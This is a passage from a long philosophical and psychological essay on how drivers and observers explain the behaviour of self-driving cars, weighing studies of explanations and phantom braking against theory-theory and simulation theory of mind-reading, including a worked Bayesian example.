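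This is a correlation between two judgements the same person made about the same explanation. A rater who liked an explanation may have scored it generously on every scale, and explanations that were longer or named more causes also scored higher. An experiment could separate these possibilities by adding a purpose to some explanations and a different detail of equal length to others.

The low scores for counterfactuals may have a simpler cause, which is that raters had to judge the answers as explanations when writers had been asked only for "changes to the scenario so that the blue vehicle takes different actions". One writer answered that the car could have kept going and maybe hit the people walking. Raters gave this 2.13 out of 5, which seems fair if it is judged as an explanation of why the car stopped.

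Other experiments don't suggest that people dislike counterfactuals in general. Gyevnar and colleagues themselves cite work by Celar and Byrne on an algorithm that judged whether someone was over the alcohol limit for driving. People were more satisfied when told that three units would have kept the person under the limit than when told that five units had put them over it. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) tested software agents built around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. People preferred contrastive explanations, which address why the agent did one thing and not another, in two scenarios and full explanations in two others. The best type of explanation probably depends on what the listener is puzzled about.

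By the raters' scores, 73% of the explanations combined at least two types. One writer said "The blue car saw the crossing and slowed down", which is mechanistic under this scheme, and then said that the car stopped so that the pedestrians could cross. Owners in the interviews moved between styles just as easily.

### Did it matter who was driving?

Gyevnar and colleagues report that raters found about as much purpose in the explanations whether or not the writer had been explaining a self-driving car (*p* = .40), and judged their quality about equal (*p* = .44). A large *p*-value alone can't show that two things are the same, so the researchers also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how well two models predict the data. Both were 0.02, meaning the data were about fifty times as likely under the model that left out whether the car was self-driving.

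That isn't strong evidence, because only the writers received different labels. The raters all judged statements such as "This explanation of why the self-driving car behaved as it did is satisfying", so none of them judged an explanation as an account of what a human driver had done. The hypothesis was that people would find purposes less satisfying as explanations of a machine than of a person. To test it, the researchers would have needed some raters who believed that a person was driving.

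The null result therefore concerns how people write explanations, and provides little evidence about how they receive them. Even for writing, it rests on 54 people, about 27 with each label, and the thousands of ratings of their sentences do not make that sample larger. The contrast between the labels was also weak, because the scenes were animated from above with nobody visible, and people routinely say that "a car" cut them off when they mean its driver. Some writers in the "car" group may never have thought about who was driving.

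The instructions also gave both groups a purpose to write about. Writers learned the blue car's destination before they answered, and the teleological prompt asked why it had acted as it did "to reach its goal". Anyone who thinks software has no goals would have found it hard to say so without refusing the question. The answers can therefore show that people will talk about a car's goal after a researcher has told them what it is, but not that they would do so unprompted.

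The plain descriptions seem to be better evidence, because that prompt asked only what the car did. The researchers searched them for a list of keywords that they took as signs of purpose, and still found matches in 138 of 361 descriptions (38%). "Wait to" had 78 matches, more than the next three phrases together, while "in order to" had only 13. A writer who says that the car waited for the pedestrians to cross may be crediting it with an intention, but this is also the ordinary way to say that it stood still until they had gone. The writers also knew the car's destination by then, and could answer the prompts in any order.

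The 38% also covers descriptions by both groups of writers, so it is not a figure for self-driving cars alone. The explanations are public, in the HEADD (Human Explanations for Autonomous Driving Decisions) dataset. Other researchers could have people judge which descriptions really mention a purpose, without knowing which label the writer saw. This would take little work and would be a much better test of whether people volunteer purposes for a self-driving car as often as for an ordinary one.

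Neither driving experiment seems to have been replicated yet. Together the two experiments make it likely that people readily explain a self-driving car by its goals, and that any difference from how they explain a human driver is not enormous. Neither had enough participants or the right design to rule out a moderate difference.

### Similar explanations, different verdicts

People can explain a car and a driver in the same way and still judge them differently. *Teaching Experimental Philosophy to Beginners (Part 2)* (Bauer, 2025) reports a student survey in which 420 people in Germany read about a car that could not brake in time for a pedestrian. Of those who read about a self-driving car, 56% said that it was not morally responsible, compared with 42% who said so of a human driver.

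There is no simple rule that people are harsher, or more lenient, towards machines than towards human drivers. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim* (2026), a study of mock jurors, contrasts two earlier experiments. Awad and colleagues found that when a human and an automated system shared the driving and both made a mistake, people blamed the automated system less than the human. Franklin and colleagues found that people blamed automated drivers more in every situation tested.

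People also don't need to think the car is much like a person to explain it as they explain a human driver. Ladak, Wilks and colleagues (2025), in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, had 975 Americans rate AI systems, people, animals and objects. Participants rated a Tesla with Full Self-Driving highest of the 14 AI systems on moral agency, the capacity to do right or wrong. They rated it level with a chimpanzee, and below a corporation and an adult human.

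### From the clip to the driver's seat

Participants in the explanation experiments looked at a screen, with nothing at stake. Unlike a driver, viewers of the animated scenes watched from above, where they could see a crossing that a building hid from the car, and they could watch the scene again before answering. Gyevnar and colleagues note that they kept the scenes simple enough for people to identify the reason for the car's behaviour. None of the 14 scenes resembles phantom braking. Viewers also had no decision to make, whereas the owners Perry and Ammari interviewed had to be ready to take over.

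Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, come closest to comparing how people explain self-driving cars and human drivers. They observed professional safety drivers supervising a real car on a private track. The car's planner was a neural network trained on 80 hours of expert human driving, and a display showed how strongly the network's internal state matched familiar situations, such as being close to another vehicle. The car soon behaved in surprising ways that the researchers had not planned.

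The car kept stopping just before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver thought the zone was the reason, but the display indicated that it was some parked cars. When the driver steered away from them and switched the system back on, the car drove on. Elsewhere it stopped beside a traffic cone, and the driver blamed the cone. The team removed the cone, but the car still stopped in the same place. According to the display, the network was treating the scene as if a vehicle had stopped ahead, although there was none.

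Both guesses were wrong, but they were sensible and would probably have been right about a human driver, who might well stop for a cone but not for a vehicle that isn't there. In both cases, the drivers looked for something that would have given a person a reason to stop.

Kenny and colleagues later showed replays to 30 members of the public and nine of the company's drivers and engineers. Before seeing the display's readings, the members of the public mostly gave reasons similar to the safety drivers' first guesses. This is some evidence that people watching a clip think like people in the car, but it is limited because the viewers had just rated two possible reasons that the researchers offered them, and may have repeated one in their own words. The study also had no human-driven car for comparison.

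People in the car could test their guesses, as they did with the parked cars and the cone, but the viewers had only the recording. In a third set of trials, the car stopped safely for a cyclist every time. The researchers later found that the planner received no information about cyclists and that a separate backup system had been applying the brakes. Anyone watching would have said that the car had seen the cyclist and braked, although the display showed a chance of under one per cent that a cyclist was nearby. The safety driver did not know what the researchers later found, but had noticed the low reading during the trials and begun to switch the automated driving system on at lower speeds.

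## What does theory-theory predict about drivers, and does it fit?

The safety driver who blamed a traffic cone for a stop was looking for a hidden cause, and picked one that would have stopped a person. According to theory-theory, the driver was using a tacit theory of mind to infer the mental states behind an action. On this view, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, people understand minds with the same sort of tools they use for things without minds. It would then be no surprise that they apply the theory to a car. It is harder to show that drivers use such a theory and don't just talk as if they did.

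### Belief and desire as terms in a theory

*Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications* (Lewis, 1972) explains how a theory can give meaning to words that nobody has defined. In its example, a detective tells a assembled household that X, Y and Z conspired to murder Mr Body, that Y set a time bomb in the attic, that X met Z in the billiard room, and so on. Nobody has heard the names before, but by the end everyone understands that each stands for whoever did what the story says X, Y or Z did. If Plum, Peacock and Mustard did those things, then X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

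Lewis put this formally. Write the whole story as T[t₁, …, tₙ], where the t's are the new names, and replace the names with variables. The definition is then

(t₁, …, tₙ) = the one and only (x₁, …, xₙ) for which T[x₁, …, xₙ] is true

He proposed treating common-sense psychology as a story of this kind. It consists of platitudes that everyone knows, mostly about what people in certain mental states tend to think and do when they see or feel certain things. "Belief" and "desire" name whatever states play the parts the platitudes describe. The belief that the road continues, for example, is whatever state normally results from seeing road ahead and leads someone who wants to get home to keep driving. The definition doesn't require the state to be in a brain, so whether a car can have it depends on what goes on inside the car.

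The story need not be perfectly true. If the detective says that Y went to the attic at 11:17 and it was really 11:37, nobody fits the story exactly, but Lewis thought the names should still refer to the people who fit it best, provided they fit it well enough. If nobody does, the names refer to no one. Similarly, a driver's talk of what the car "believes" could still refer to something real if the driver is mistaken about some of how cars work, but not if the driver is mistaken about too much of it.

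This is a claim about what mental words mean, whereas theory-theory is a claim about how people read minds. Hartner (2016), in *Folk Psychology Revisited*, complains that philosophers often conflate the two. A driver might use words that get their meaning from a theory but reach an explanation another way, perhaps by imagining being in the car's place. Lewis also relied on his own sense of what everybody knows. But according to an earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, only research could establish which platitudes people accept, and by 1994 Lewis himself thought gathering platitudes was not enough, because folk psychology is tacit, like knowledge of grammar.

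### A car waits at a crossing

Churchland (1981), in *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, wrote some of the laws out. In physics, anything of mass *m* under a net force *f* accelerates at *f*/*m*. Churchland argued that the laws of folk psychology have the same structure, with propositions in place of numbers. His law for action, slightly reworded, is:

If an agent wants an outcome, believes that a particular action would bring it about, and can take that action, then the agent will take it, unless it has a conflicting desire or prefers another way to get the outcome.

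Suppose an automated car waits at a crossing while a pedestrian walks over. By the folk-psychological law, if the car wants the pedestrian to cross unhurt, believes that waiting will achieve this, and is able to wait, then it waits. Someone who accepts these conditions can predict that the car will wait, and someone who sees it wait can use the same law in reverse to attribute the desire and the belief to it.

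Using the psychological law to infer the car's beliefs and desires from its behavior doesn't give a unique answer. The car might want to obey traffic law or to protect its bumper, and either desire would explain the waiting equally well. If the car instead drives on with the pedestrian still in the road, an observer can keep the psychological law by concluding that the car wanted something else more, or that it didn't recognize the pedestrian as a person.

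People may not need the law for a case this ordinary. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument by the philosopher Daniel Hutto about predicting that a driver called Betty will stop at a red light. Someone could reason that Betty wants to be safe and believes that stopping is safest, but Hutto suspects that people just rely on the generalisation that most drivers stop at red lights. An owner who expects a car to wait at a crossing because it waited there yesterday is doing the same. The two ways of predicting would differ in an unfamiliar case, such as a person in a wheelchair crossing where there are no markings. A rule about crossings wouldn't help there, but an owner who thinks that the car wants to avoid hurting people would still have a reason to expect it to wait.

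Churchland also held that one can read a mind without resembling it. A Martian with a very different psychology could apply the laws of folk psychology to human beings and correctly ascribe beliefs to them. By the same reasoning, a human being could apply those laws to a machine such as an automated car, though the laws might turn out to be false of the machine.

He also thought the laws of folk psychology were probably false of people. He pointed out that it explains almost nothing about sleep, memory, learning or how a fielder catches a ball on the run, and he thought it had hardly improved since Sophocles. In his view, people once applied it literally to the angry wind and the furious sea, and have since restricted it to humans and the higher animals. An owner who explains a Tesla's behavior by what it wants, and means this literally, is extending the theory to inanimate things again.

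### Child scientists and innate modules

Theory-theorists disagree about where people get the theory. The developmental psychologists Alison Gopnik and Henry Wellman argue that children construct it from evidence, much as scientists do. A well-known 1983 experiment by Wimmer and Perner illustrates the kind of change they mean. A puppet called Maxi puts his chocolate in one box, and his mother moves it to another while he is out. When asked where Maxi will look, children up to about four typically choose the box where the chocolate is now, while children over five typically choose the one where he left it. On the usual interpretation, the younger children don't yet understand that a belief can be false. The owner whose Tesla stopped at the crest of a hill needed this idea, because he explained the stop by what the car took the road to be like rather than what the road was actually like.

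Gopnik compares the child's progress to a pattern she finds in the history of science. When an observation doesn't fit their theory, scientists first dismiss it as noise. If more such observations follow, they patch the theory with special assumptions and eventually replace it, at first only for the most troublesome cases.

The rival version holds that people are born with a mental module for mind-reading, which experience triggers and tunes but doesn't build. Its defenders, including the psychologist Alan Leslie, argue that most children go through the same stages at similar ages, whereas children who each worked out their own theory, as scientists do, would presumably arrive at different theories at different times. They also argue that five-year-olds know more about minds than their surroundings could have taught them.

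Neither argument is decisive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Chinese and Iranian children tend to understand that someone can lack knowledge before they understand that people can hold different beliefs, while most children tested in the United States, Canada, Australia and Germany learn the two in the opposite order. And if people often manage with generalisations like the one about red lights, five-year-olds may need less knowledge of minds than the second argument assumes.

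The two versions suggest different things about drivers. If adults keep revising their theories as scientists do, an owner who learns how a neural network works should come to explain the car differently. But a module in the philosopher Jerry Fodor's strict sense does not draw on the rest of what a person knows. If drivers rely on one, an engineer's first impression of a hesitant car should be much like anyone else's, and the engineer would have to correct it afterwards.

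The Delft interviewee who said that the car "starts panicking", and then took most of it back, did something like this. But anyone who uses a figure of speech and then explains it does the same. A better test would be to ask engineers and other owners to explain a surprising manoeuvre under time pressure and then give them time to reconsider.

### Inverse planning

Churchland's law doesn't specify which of several possible desires and beliefs an observer should choose. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, use probabilities to make the choice. They start with a model of how an agent plans, then reason backward from the agent's actions to the mental states that probably produced them.

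The forward model is a Markov decision problem, which lists the situations an agent can be in, the actions open to it, and what each action costs. In the simple mazes that Baker and colleagues used, a straight step costs 1 unit, a diagonal step √2 and standing still 1, until the agent reaches its goal. A sensible agent therefore takes the shortest path. Real agents are less reliable, so the model gives each action *a* a probability in proportion to

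exp(β × value of a)

The value is higher when choosing *a* leaves the agent with a smaller expected total penalty on the way to its goal. The number β sets how consistently the agent chooses the best action. The agent nearly always does so when β is high, but its choices become more random as β falls.

To get from actions back to goals, Baker and colleagues use Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions, environment) ∝ P(actions | goal, environment) × P(goal | environment)

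The last term is the prior, the probability of each goal before the agent has moved. The middle term, the likelihood, comes from the planning model and measures how probable the observed actions would be if the agent had a given goal. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplying the prior by the likelihood for each goal, then scaling the results to add up to 1, gives the posterior, the probability of each goal given the observed actions.

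In their first experiment, 16 people watched a dot move through mazes containing three possible goals and rated how likely each goal was whenever the animation paused. The model that best matched these ratings allowed the dot to change its goal on the way. People's ratings, like the model's, depended on paths the dot could have taken but didn't. When the dot went around a wall with a gap in it, people rated a goal as less likely if the dot could have reached it sooner through the gap.

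This is good evidence about how people infer goals, but it has limited bearing on cars. Participants read that the dots were intelligent aliens heading for goals, so the experiment didn't test whether people would treat a thing as an agent without being told to. The model also assumes that the agent sees everything in the maze, so it can't represent explanations such as "it couldn't see that there was road over there". Baker and colleagues do sketch a fuller version in which the agent's beliefs depend on what it can perceive.

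Success with drivers would not favour theory-theory alone either. Baker and colleagues call their model an intuitive theory, but they also present it as a formal version of Dennett's idea that people expect agents to act rationally. And they suggest that people may run their own planning machinery in reverse, which is close to what simulation theorists believe.

### A worked example: the crest of a hill

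A car that stops at the crest of a hill illustrates the fuller version, using invented numbers. Before the car reaches the crest, the driver considers three possibilities and gives each a prior probability. The next column shows how likely the car would be to stop in each case.

| Possibility | Prior | Chance of stopping | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The car did not detect the road beyond | 0.05 | 0.6 | 0.03 | 75% |
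| The car detected an obstacle that the driver missed | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.009 | 23% |
| All normal | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.00094 | 2% |

The products add up to 0.03994, and dividing each by this total gives the posteriors. "All normal" falls from 94% to 2%, because a car with nothing wrong would hardly ever stop there. An obstacle would make a stop more likely than an undetected road would, but its prior was much lower, so it comes second.

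The result can also be used to predict whether the car will stop again. If a car that misses the road at one crest will also miss it at the next, and any obstacle was only at the first, the chance of another stop is about 0.75 × 0.6, or 45%, up from 4% before the first stop.

The column of chances is the weak point, because drivers have spent years learning how other people drive and have much less experience of automated cars. A person who can't see where the road goes will often stop, a person who sees something in the way nearly always will, and a person with a clear view of a clear road almost never does. Suppose that this car stops at two in every hundred clear crests for no reason that a person would have, instead of one in a thousand. The probability of "all normal" is then 33% instead of 2%, and that of the undetected road drops to 52%. A driver who reasoned faultlessly could still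 get a badly wrong answer, because the chances were based on human drivers.

A cause missing from the driver's list ends up with an even lower probability. Suppose the car really stopped because of the way the light fell on the road, a pattern that its training had happened to connect with braking. A driver who has never thought of this has in effect given it a prior of zero, so its probability stays at zero however often the car stops. If the driver had given it a prior of 0.02, taken from "all normal", and a 0.9 chance of causing a stop, its probability would have ended at 31%.

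When the car repeatedly behaves in ways that every possibility on the list makes improbable, the list is probably too short. Bayes' rule can help detect this, but it can't supply the missing possibility.

### One vocabulary for people and cars

Churchland's law does not restrict *x* to human beings. If drivers apply laws like this one, they should explain cars in the same terms they use for people. The Swedish and American experiments broadly support this prediction, though neither could rule out a moderate difference between explanations of cars and explanations of people.

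But the wording of an explanation is a poor guide to the reasoning behind it. The social psychologist Lee Ross compared "Jack bought the house because it was secluded" with "Jill bought the house because she wanted privacy". Researchers would normally classify the first as about the situation and the second as about the person, although most people would say that Jack and Jill had the same reason. "It stopped because there were pedestrians" and "it wanted to let the pedestrians cross" may differ just as little. A count of mental verbs would miss the belief-desire reasoning behind the first remark about the car.

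People explain one another mechanically too, so drivers' explanations by slush and worn lane markings need not count against a single vocabulary. The psychologist Bertram Malle found that people explain unintentional behaviour, such as slipping on an icy step, much as they explain the behaviour of objects. They sometimes explain even intentional actions by describing where the reasons came from, as when they say that a woman bought vitamin C because a magazine article had convinced her that it worked. The New Jersey owner who blamed his car's hesitation on the precautions in its algorithms gave a similar kind of explanation.

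Theory-theory faces a more serious difficulty, because people also have what Hartner calls a folk physics, an untrained understanding of how bodies move and fall. If drivers have a theory of minds and a theory of objects, and can apply either to a car, then almost anything they say is compatible with theory-theory. To make a prediction that could fail, a theory-theorist would have to specify when drivers use each one. Perhaps they look for reasons when the behaviour seems intentional and for other causes when it doesn't. That might explain why the Swedish participants agreed less about the driverless car, since they also disagreed about which of its actions were intentional. But this is a guess made after seeing the results, and it needs its own experiment.

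### Revision and repair

Drivers change their minds with experience. A Tesla owner in North Carolina told Perry and Ammari that on his first drive he was "extremely cautious because I didn't trust it", and that he raised the aggressiveness setting as he got to know the software. The Virginian learned to step in when he left the highway for a rural road, because "that puppy doesn't slow down as fast as it should". Drivers also learn from reports. The Californian who disliked "Chill" used some Autopilot features less after reading about another owner's accident.

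These owners revised their opinion of the car, but none of them gave up the general theory that agents do what they believe will get them what they want. People learn about a new colleague in the same way, by finding out what she notices and cares about, without changing the general theory. This fits Churchland's view that the theory has hardly changed in over two thousand years. It gives little support to Gopnik and Wellman, because any account of learning predicts that owners will learn what their cars do.

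The car may change as well. The North Carolina owner's Tesla used to jerk at the gravel road to his house, and he repeatedly pressed a button that sends a recording to the engineers. The problem later improved, and he guessed that an update had fixed it. If an owner's expectations change over a year, he may have come to understand the car better, or its software may have changed.

Theory-theory predicts that when the car does something that makes no sense, drivers will keep the laws and add an assumption. Baker and colleagues open with the example of a woman walking down the street who suddenly stops, turns and runs the other way. She may be behaving erratically, she may have changed her mind, or she may have finished an errand that nobody noticed. Their models reproduce these interpretations with a low β, a change of goal and a subgoal, respectively.

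Drivers' remarks about phantom braking fit this pattern quite well. Calling the car a "drunk toddler", or saying that it brakes "randomly", amounts to assigning it a low β. The owner who suggested an "optical illusion" attributed a false perceptual belief to the car. In Gopnik's terms, saying "randomly" dismisses the anomaly as noise, while suggesting an illusion patches the theory. Drivers who connected the braking with Tesla's removal of radar looked for a cause in the hardware rather than in the car's beliefs, which is perhaps the nearest any of them came to replacing the theory for the troublesome cases.

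Examples of repair are common because it is easy to save an explanation by adding an assumption. Churchland's law doesn't apply to an agent with a conflicting desire, and an observer can always suppose there is one. People also patch their ideas about tomatoes and central heating, so repair alone doesn't support theory-theory. The added assumption would have to be about the car's mental states and lead the driver to expect something new. The Delft driver's explanation about the wide lane meets both conditions, but the one about the optical illusion doesn't.

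### Mistakes that follow the human pattern

If drivers judge what an automated car is likely to do by what a person would be likely to do, their mistakes should follow a pattern. They should expect the car to stop for whatever would make a person stop, and to manage whatever a person of similar skill could manage. This is the most informative of theory-theory's predictions, because a driver's error can reveal an assumption that would go unnoticed if the driver had answered correctly.

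Theory-theory fits the safety drivers' wrong guesses about the pick-up zone and the cone well. It also fits the mistake of the newer users in Iowa who expected Autopilot to handle red lights. A human driver who can hold a lane at highway speed can also stop at a red light, so someone who thinks of Autopilot as a human driver would expect it to do both. But the Iowa participants may have got the idea from Tesla's reputation.

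Experienced owners often expect their cars to behave unlike human drivers. The man in Tennessee had learned that his car would swerve for a deer but drive straight through a large box. He can't have got that rule from his knowledge of people, because no human driver behaves that way. Drivers may rely most on what they know about people when a car does something new, and less once it has done the same thing often enough for them to learn what to expect. The safety drivers fit this too, since they were professionals and still reasoned in human terms about behaviour they hadn't seen before.

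The laws may also be less accurate about human drivers than this comparison assumes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Peter Carruthers argued in 2025 that belief-desire explanation deals badly with habits and with fast, skilled action, and much of driving is both. Someone who sees a ball in the road may brake before forming any belief about a child, but most people would still explain it by saying "she thought a child might follow."

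Simulation theory predicts similar mistakes, because drivers who imagine themselves in the car's place will also find human reasons for what it does. So the mistakes are evidence that people use what they know about human drivers, but don't show whether that knowledge takes the form of a theory.

### Two meanings of "folk theory"

Perry and Ammari say that drivers build "folk theories" of their cars, which sounds like direct support for theory-theory. They take the term from research on social media, where it means users' informal ideas about how an algorithm works, based on experience rather than technical knowledge. They cite a study by Siles and colleagues, which found that Spotify users had two such theories of the company's recommendations. In one, the algorithm is a social being that watches its users, and in the other it is a machine they can train.

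In this sense a folk theory is any ordinary user's idea of how a device works. Theory-theory is a claim about what lets people read minds, and a driver can have a folk theory of the car without reading a mind. The Maryland owner's belief that his Tesla avoids only things that look like cones is a folk theory, and so is the Texan's belief that his Mitsubishi follows the painted line and stops working when it loses the line. Both beliefs are useful, and neither attributes wants or beliefs to the car. They show that drivers theorise about cars, as people do about boilers and the weather, but not that drivers use a theory of mind to do it.

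Someone can also attribute a mind to the device without any idea of how it works. A passenger who knows nothing about cameras or neural networks may say that the car is waiting because it thinks the cyclist is about to turn. If theory-theory is right, that remark draws on a large tacit theory about agents, not about cars.

Drivers' words alone don't show which of these is at work. Hartner warns that using a mental term doesn't prove the speaker is applying the concept, since people often repeat phrases they only partly understand. An owner who says the car "makes decisions" may have picked up the phrase from Tesla's manual.

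Drivers' predictions about a car would be better evidence than the words they use to describe it. In Churchland's law, the same belief leads to different actions when the desire changes. An experimenter could show people a car that drifts towards the exit wherever the dotted line is missing, and ask what it would do at the same spot if its route left the highway there. People who have only learned that the car drifts at such places have no reason to expect anything else. People who think it is trying to stay in the middle but misjudges the lane should expect something different once it is trying to leave.

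## What does simulation theory predict about drivers, and does it fit?

To predict what the car will do at the missing dotted line, someone could also imagine steering from where the cameras are, mistaking the widened road for a single lane and wanting to leave the highway, and then see where they would steer. According to simulation theory, people usually read minds this way. They don't need a theory of mind, meaning general knowledge of how beliefs and desires cause behaviour, because their own minds already turn beliefs and desires into decisions.

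Modern simulation theory dates from 1986, when the philosophers Robert Gordon and Jane Heal each published a paper criticising theory-theory. Alvin Goldman soon became another leading defender. In *Folk Psychology*, Stich and Nichols (1992), two of their main critics, explain the idea by comparing it to testing an aircraft. An engineer who wants to know how a new plane will behave can calculate it from aerodynamic theory, or put a model in a wind tunnel and watch. When people simulate one another, they use their own minds as the model.

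### Deciding without acting

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of Frank, who is standing outside a café, wants a beer and believes he can buy one inside. To predict what he will do, an observer imagines having the same desire and belief. The observer's own decision-making processes these pretend inputs as it would real ones and produces a decision to go in. Because the process runs "off-line", disconnected from action, the observer does not go in but attributes the decision to Frank.

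To explain an action that has already happened, people try out pretend inputs until they find some that would have led them to do the same. Usually, several different inputs would have done so. Stich and Nichols imagine a stranger in a restaurant who speaks to them in a foreign language. The stranger might want to ask a question, impress them or make them laugh. Gordon thought that people settle on the explanation that requires the least pretending, meaning the smallest departure from the world as they see it.

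Goldman argued that people need this off-line ability anyway. A designated driver whose friends are still choosing a restaurant can plan the route to each one. Goldman thought the driver does this by pretending to have each destination as a goal and deciding how to get there. Stich and Nichols (1995), in *Second Thoughts on Simulation*, reply that the driver may just be working out the best route, as an engineer works out how to build a bridge, without pretending anything.

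### Where Gordon, Heal and Goldman differ

Goldman divides mind-reading into three stages. A driver who simulates a waiting car first reaches a pretend decision to wait, then notices by introspection what kind of mental state this is, and finally judges that the car has decided to wait.

In Gordon's account, which leaves out introspection, the driver imagines being the car, so that "I" refers to the car. To find out whether the car believes the road is clear, the driver asks, from the car's position, whether the road is clear. The Delft interviewees who voiced their cars' thoughts used "I" this way, but that may just be how people tell stories, so it doesn't favour Gordon's account over Goldman's or over theory-theory.

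Heal (1994), in *Simulation vs. Theory Theory*, argues that the ability to think about someone's thoughts has to be an extension of the ability to think about what those thoughts are about, and that the debate between simulation and theory theory is not mainly about hidden mechanisms. To predict what a colleague will conclude about bank rates, for example, a person has to think about bank rates. She also restricts simulation to steps that make rational sense. If someone wants sushi and knows which restaurant to call, other people can simulate the decision to call it. But they can't simulate how a drug will change someone's mood, so they need to know the drug's effects to predict that.

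Dennett objected that imagining oneself as something else requires a theory of that thing. Someone who pretends to be a suspension bridge in a high wind can work out what happens next only from what they know about bridges. Heal and Goldman accepted this for bridges, but replied that people are enough alike for one person's mind to serve as a model of another's.

A driver can simulate an automated car without first believing that it is like a person. How closely the car's network resembles a human driver affects whether the simulation gives the right answer, not whether the driver can run it. Gordon mentions chess players who say that they picture the board from the other side even when their opponent is a computer. Such reports are weak evidence about the underlying process, though. As Stich and Nichols point out, people asked how many windows their house has often picture themselves walking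 through it, but they are using what they know about the house, not simulating anyone.

### When the driver's own knowledge leaks in

Simulation theorists expect people to make egocentric errors, attributing to others what they themselves would think or want in the same situation. By default, people attribute their own current state of mind to others, and adjust it only when they notice a relevant difference. To adjust it, they have to keep their own knowledge and preferences out of the simulation, which takes effort, and they make an egocentric error when they fail. A common example is the "curse of knowledge", in which people assume that others know what they know.

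Drivers can easily make this mistake. An owner who takes the same road every day knows that it continues beyond the crest, and may be surprised that the car lacks this information. The owner may also assume that the car sees whatever is visible through the windscreen. Anyone who watched Kenny and colleagues' test car stop for a cyclist would have made an egocentric error by concluding that the planner had detected the cyclist.

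Sitting in the driver's seat makes such errors more likely, because the driver faces the same road as the car and reacts to it without having to pretend. Stich and Nichols (1997), in *Cognitive Penetrability, Rationality and Restricted Simulation*, accept that people sometimes predict others by actually putting themselves in the same situation. Their example is an Ames room, built so that a dog can look larger than a man. A person can find out how the room will look to someone else by looking into it. This works because both viewers have human eyes, so it may fail when a driver uses their own view to judge what the car sees.

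However, egocentric errors don't show that people simulate. Stich and Nichols describe a theory-based process that would also produce them. Someone who uses a tacit theory to predict what a colleague will conclude still has to assume what else the colleague believes, and the obvious way to fill the gaps is with one's own beliefs. A driver who reasons about the car this way would also assume it knows that the road continues.

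### A hesitation at a left turn

Suppose a car is waiting to turn left across oncoming traffic. The nearest oncoming vehicle is 100 metres away and travelling at 50 kilometres an hour, so it will arrive in about seven seconds, and the turn takes four. The owner would make the turn, but the car creeps forward and then stops.

The owner's first simulation uses the owner's own view and ends in a decision to go, but the car waited, so the owner has to change something in the simulation. If a van in the opposite lane might be blocking the cameras, the owner can imagine not seeing past it and decide to wait. If nothing is in the way, the owner can reach the same decision by imagining being a learner who is terrified of a collision, or by expecting the oncoming vehicle to speed up. By Gordon's principle, the owner should blame the van when there is one, because that changes only the view. Without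 a van, the owner may have to imagine a more timid driver, which would explain why people call a car "hesitant".

The New Jersey owner who used that word gave two further reasons for his car's trouble with left turns. He told Perry and Ammari that the car "does not know" how to respond to aggressive drivers, which attributes a lack of skill to it. He also blamed precautions that the engineers had added. He may have reached the second explanation by simulating the engineers, since it is easy to imagine fearing accidents and making the car more careful. But he could equally have inferred it from what he knew about car companies.

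### What drivers should find easy and hard

If drivers simulate, they should find the car's behaviour easiest to explain when they would have done the same. The case of the man whose Tesla stopped at the crest of a hill fits this prediction, because a person who couldn't see any road ahead would stop too. Theory-theory also makes this prediction, but on the grounds that people have had the most practice explaining ordinary human behaviour.

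Drivers who simulate should also misjudge sensors that work differently from eyes. The newer users in Iowa who expected Autopilot to stop at red lights may have assumed that what was obvious to them was obvious to the car. More experienced drivers often avoid this mistake. The Delft driver who blamed slush on the radar could still see the road. Human eyesight has no equivalent of a radar that is blocked while the windscreen is clear, so the driver must have known something about the machine.

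Simulation theory predicts that drivers should fail to explain an action when no plausible pretend input would lead them to it. Phantom braking is a good test because the driver sees a clear road, wants to keep moving and may have traffic close behind. Drivers can't reach a decision to brake from their own view of the road. They can either give up, as many do when they say that the car brakes "randomly", or imagine a different view that would make them brake.

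The man from the hill first admitted that he didn't know, then very tentatively suggested the illusion of a hole. Imagining a hole on an open highway takes a lot of pretending. A simulation theorist would expect all of this.

A theory-theorist would expect this too. The driver applies the belief-desire law in reverse, inferring from the braking that the car believed harm lay ahead. The driver sees no danger, so the belief must be false, and an illusion would explain it. The driver has the same reason to be unsure of this answer.

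The Californian who suspected that overpass shadows made the car brake couldn't have reached that explanation just by imagining herself in the car's place, because people hardly ever brake for shadows. She also needed the idea that the car might mistake a shadow for an object. Given that idea, either simulation theory or theory-theory can explain how she got from the object to the braking.

A Tesla owner in North Carolina trusted his car less than a human driver in snow because he expected its phantom braking to be harder than a person's braking and to make the car lose its grip. He can't have reached this expectation by imagining how he would brake himself, since he thought the car braked differently.

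### Can ignorance of psychology mislead a simulation?

We can distinguish simulation theory from theory-theory only if we agree on what counts as a theory. Heal imagines someone who carries a spare heart and experiments on it to predict how other people's hearts will behave. The heart's parts would play the same role as the statements in a theory of hearts, so on a common definition of tacit knowledge, this person would have a tacit theory of hearts. By the same reasoning, people who use their own minds as models would have a tacit theory of minds, and the dispute would disappear. Stich and Nichols avoid this by requiring that the theory be stored outside the person's own decision-making system. For drivers, the question is then whether they explain the car with the same abilities they use to drive.

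Stich and Nichols then offer a test they sum up as "what you don't know won't hurt you". If human decision-making has a quirk that hardly anyone knows about, people who predict others from a theory will miss it, because their theory leaves it out. People who instead predict others by running their own decision-making should get it right, because their minds have the same quirk.

One of their examples is an office lottery with one-dollar tickets. Some buyers chose their ticket and others were handed one. When the seller later tried to buy the tickets back, those who had chosen asked for $8.67 on average, while the others asked for $1.96. Stich described the set-up to several large undergraduate classes, and almost no one predicted how people would behave.

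The psychologist Paul Harris replied that people who make such wrong predictions may be using the wrong pretend inputs. He was discussing another of Stich and Nichols's examples, in which people are told that a test shows they are good at some task, and go on believing it after learning that the test was bogus. Someone who reads about this learns the result and that the test was bogus at the same time, so they never hold the belief as the participants did. Stich and Nichols report that most of a handful of students still predicted wrongly when given the two pieces of information separately, but acknowledge that this was not a controlled study.

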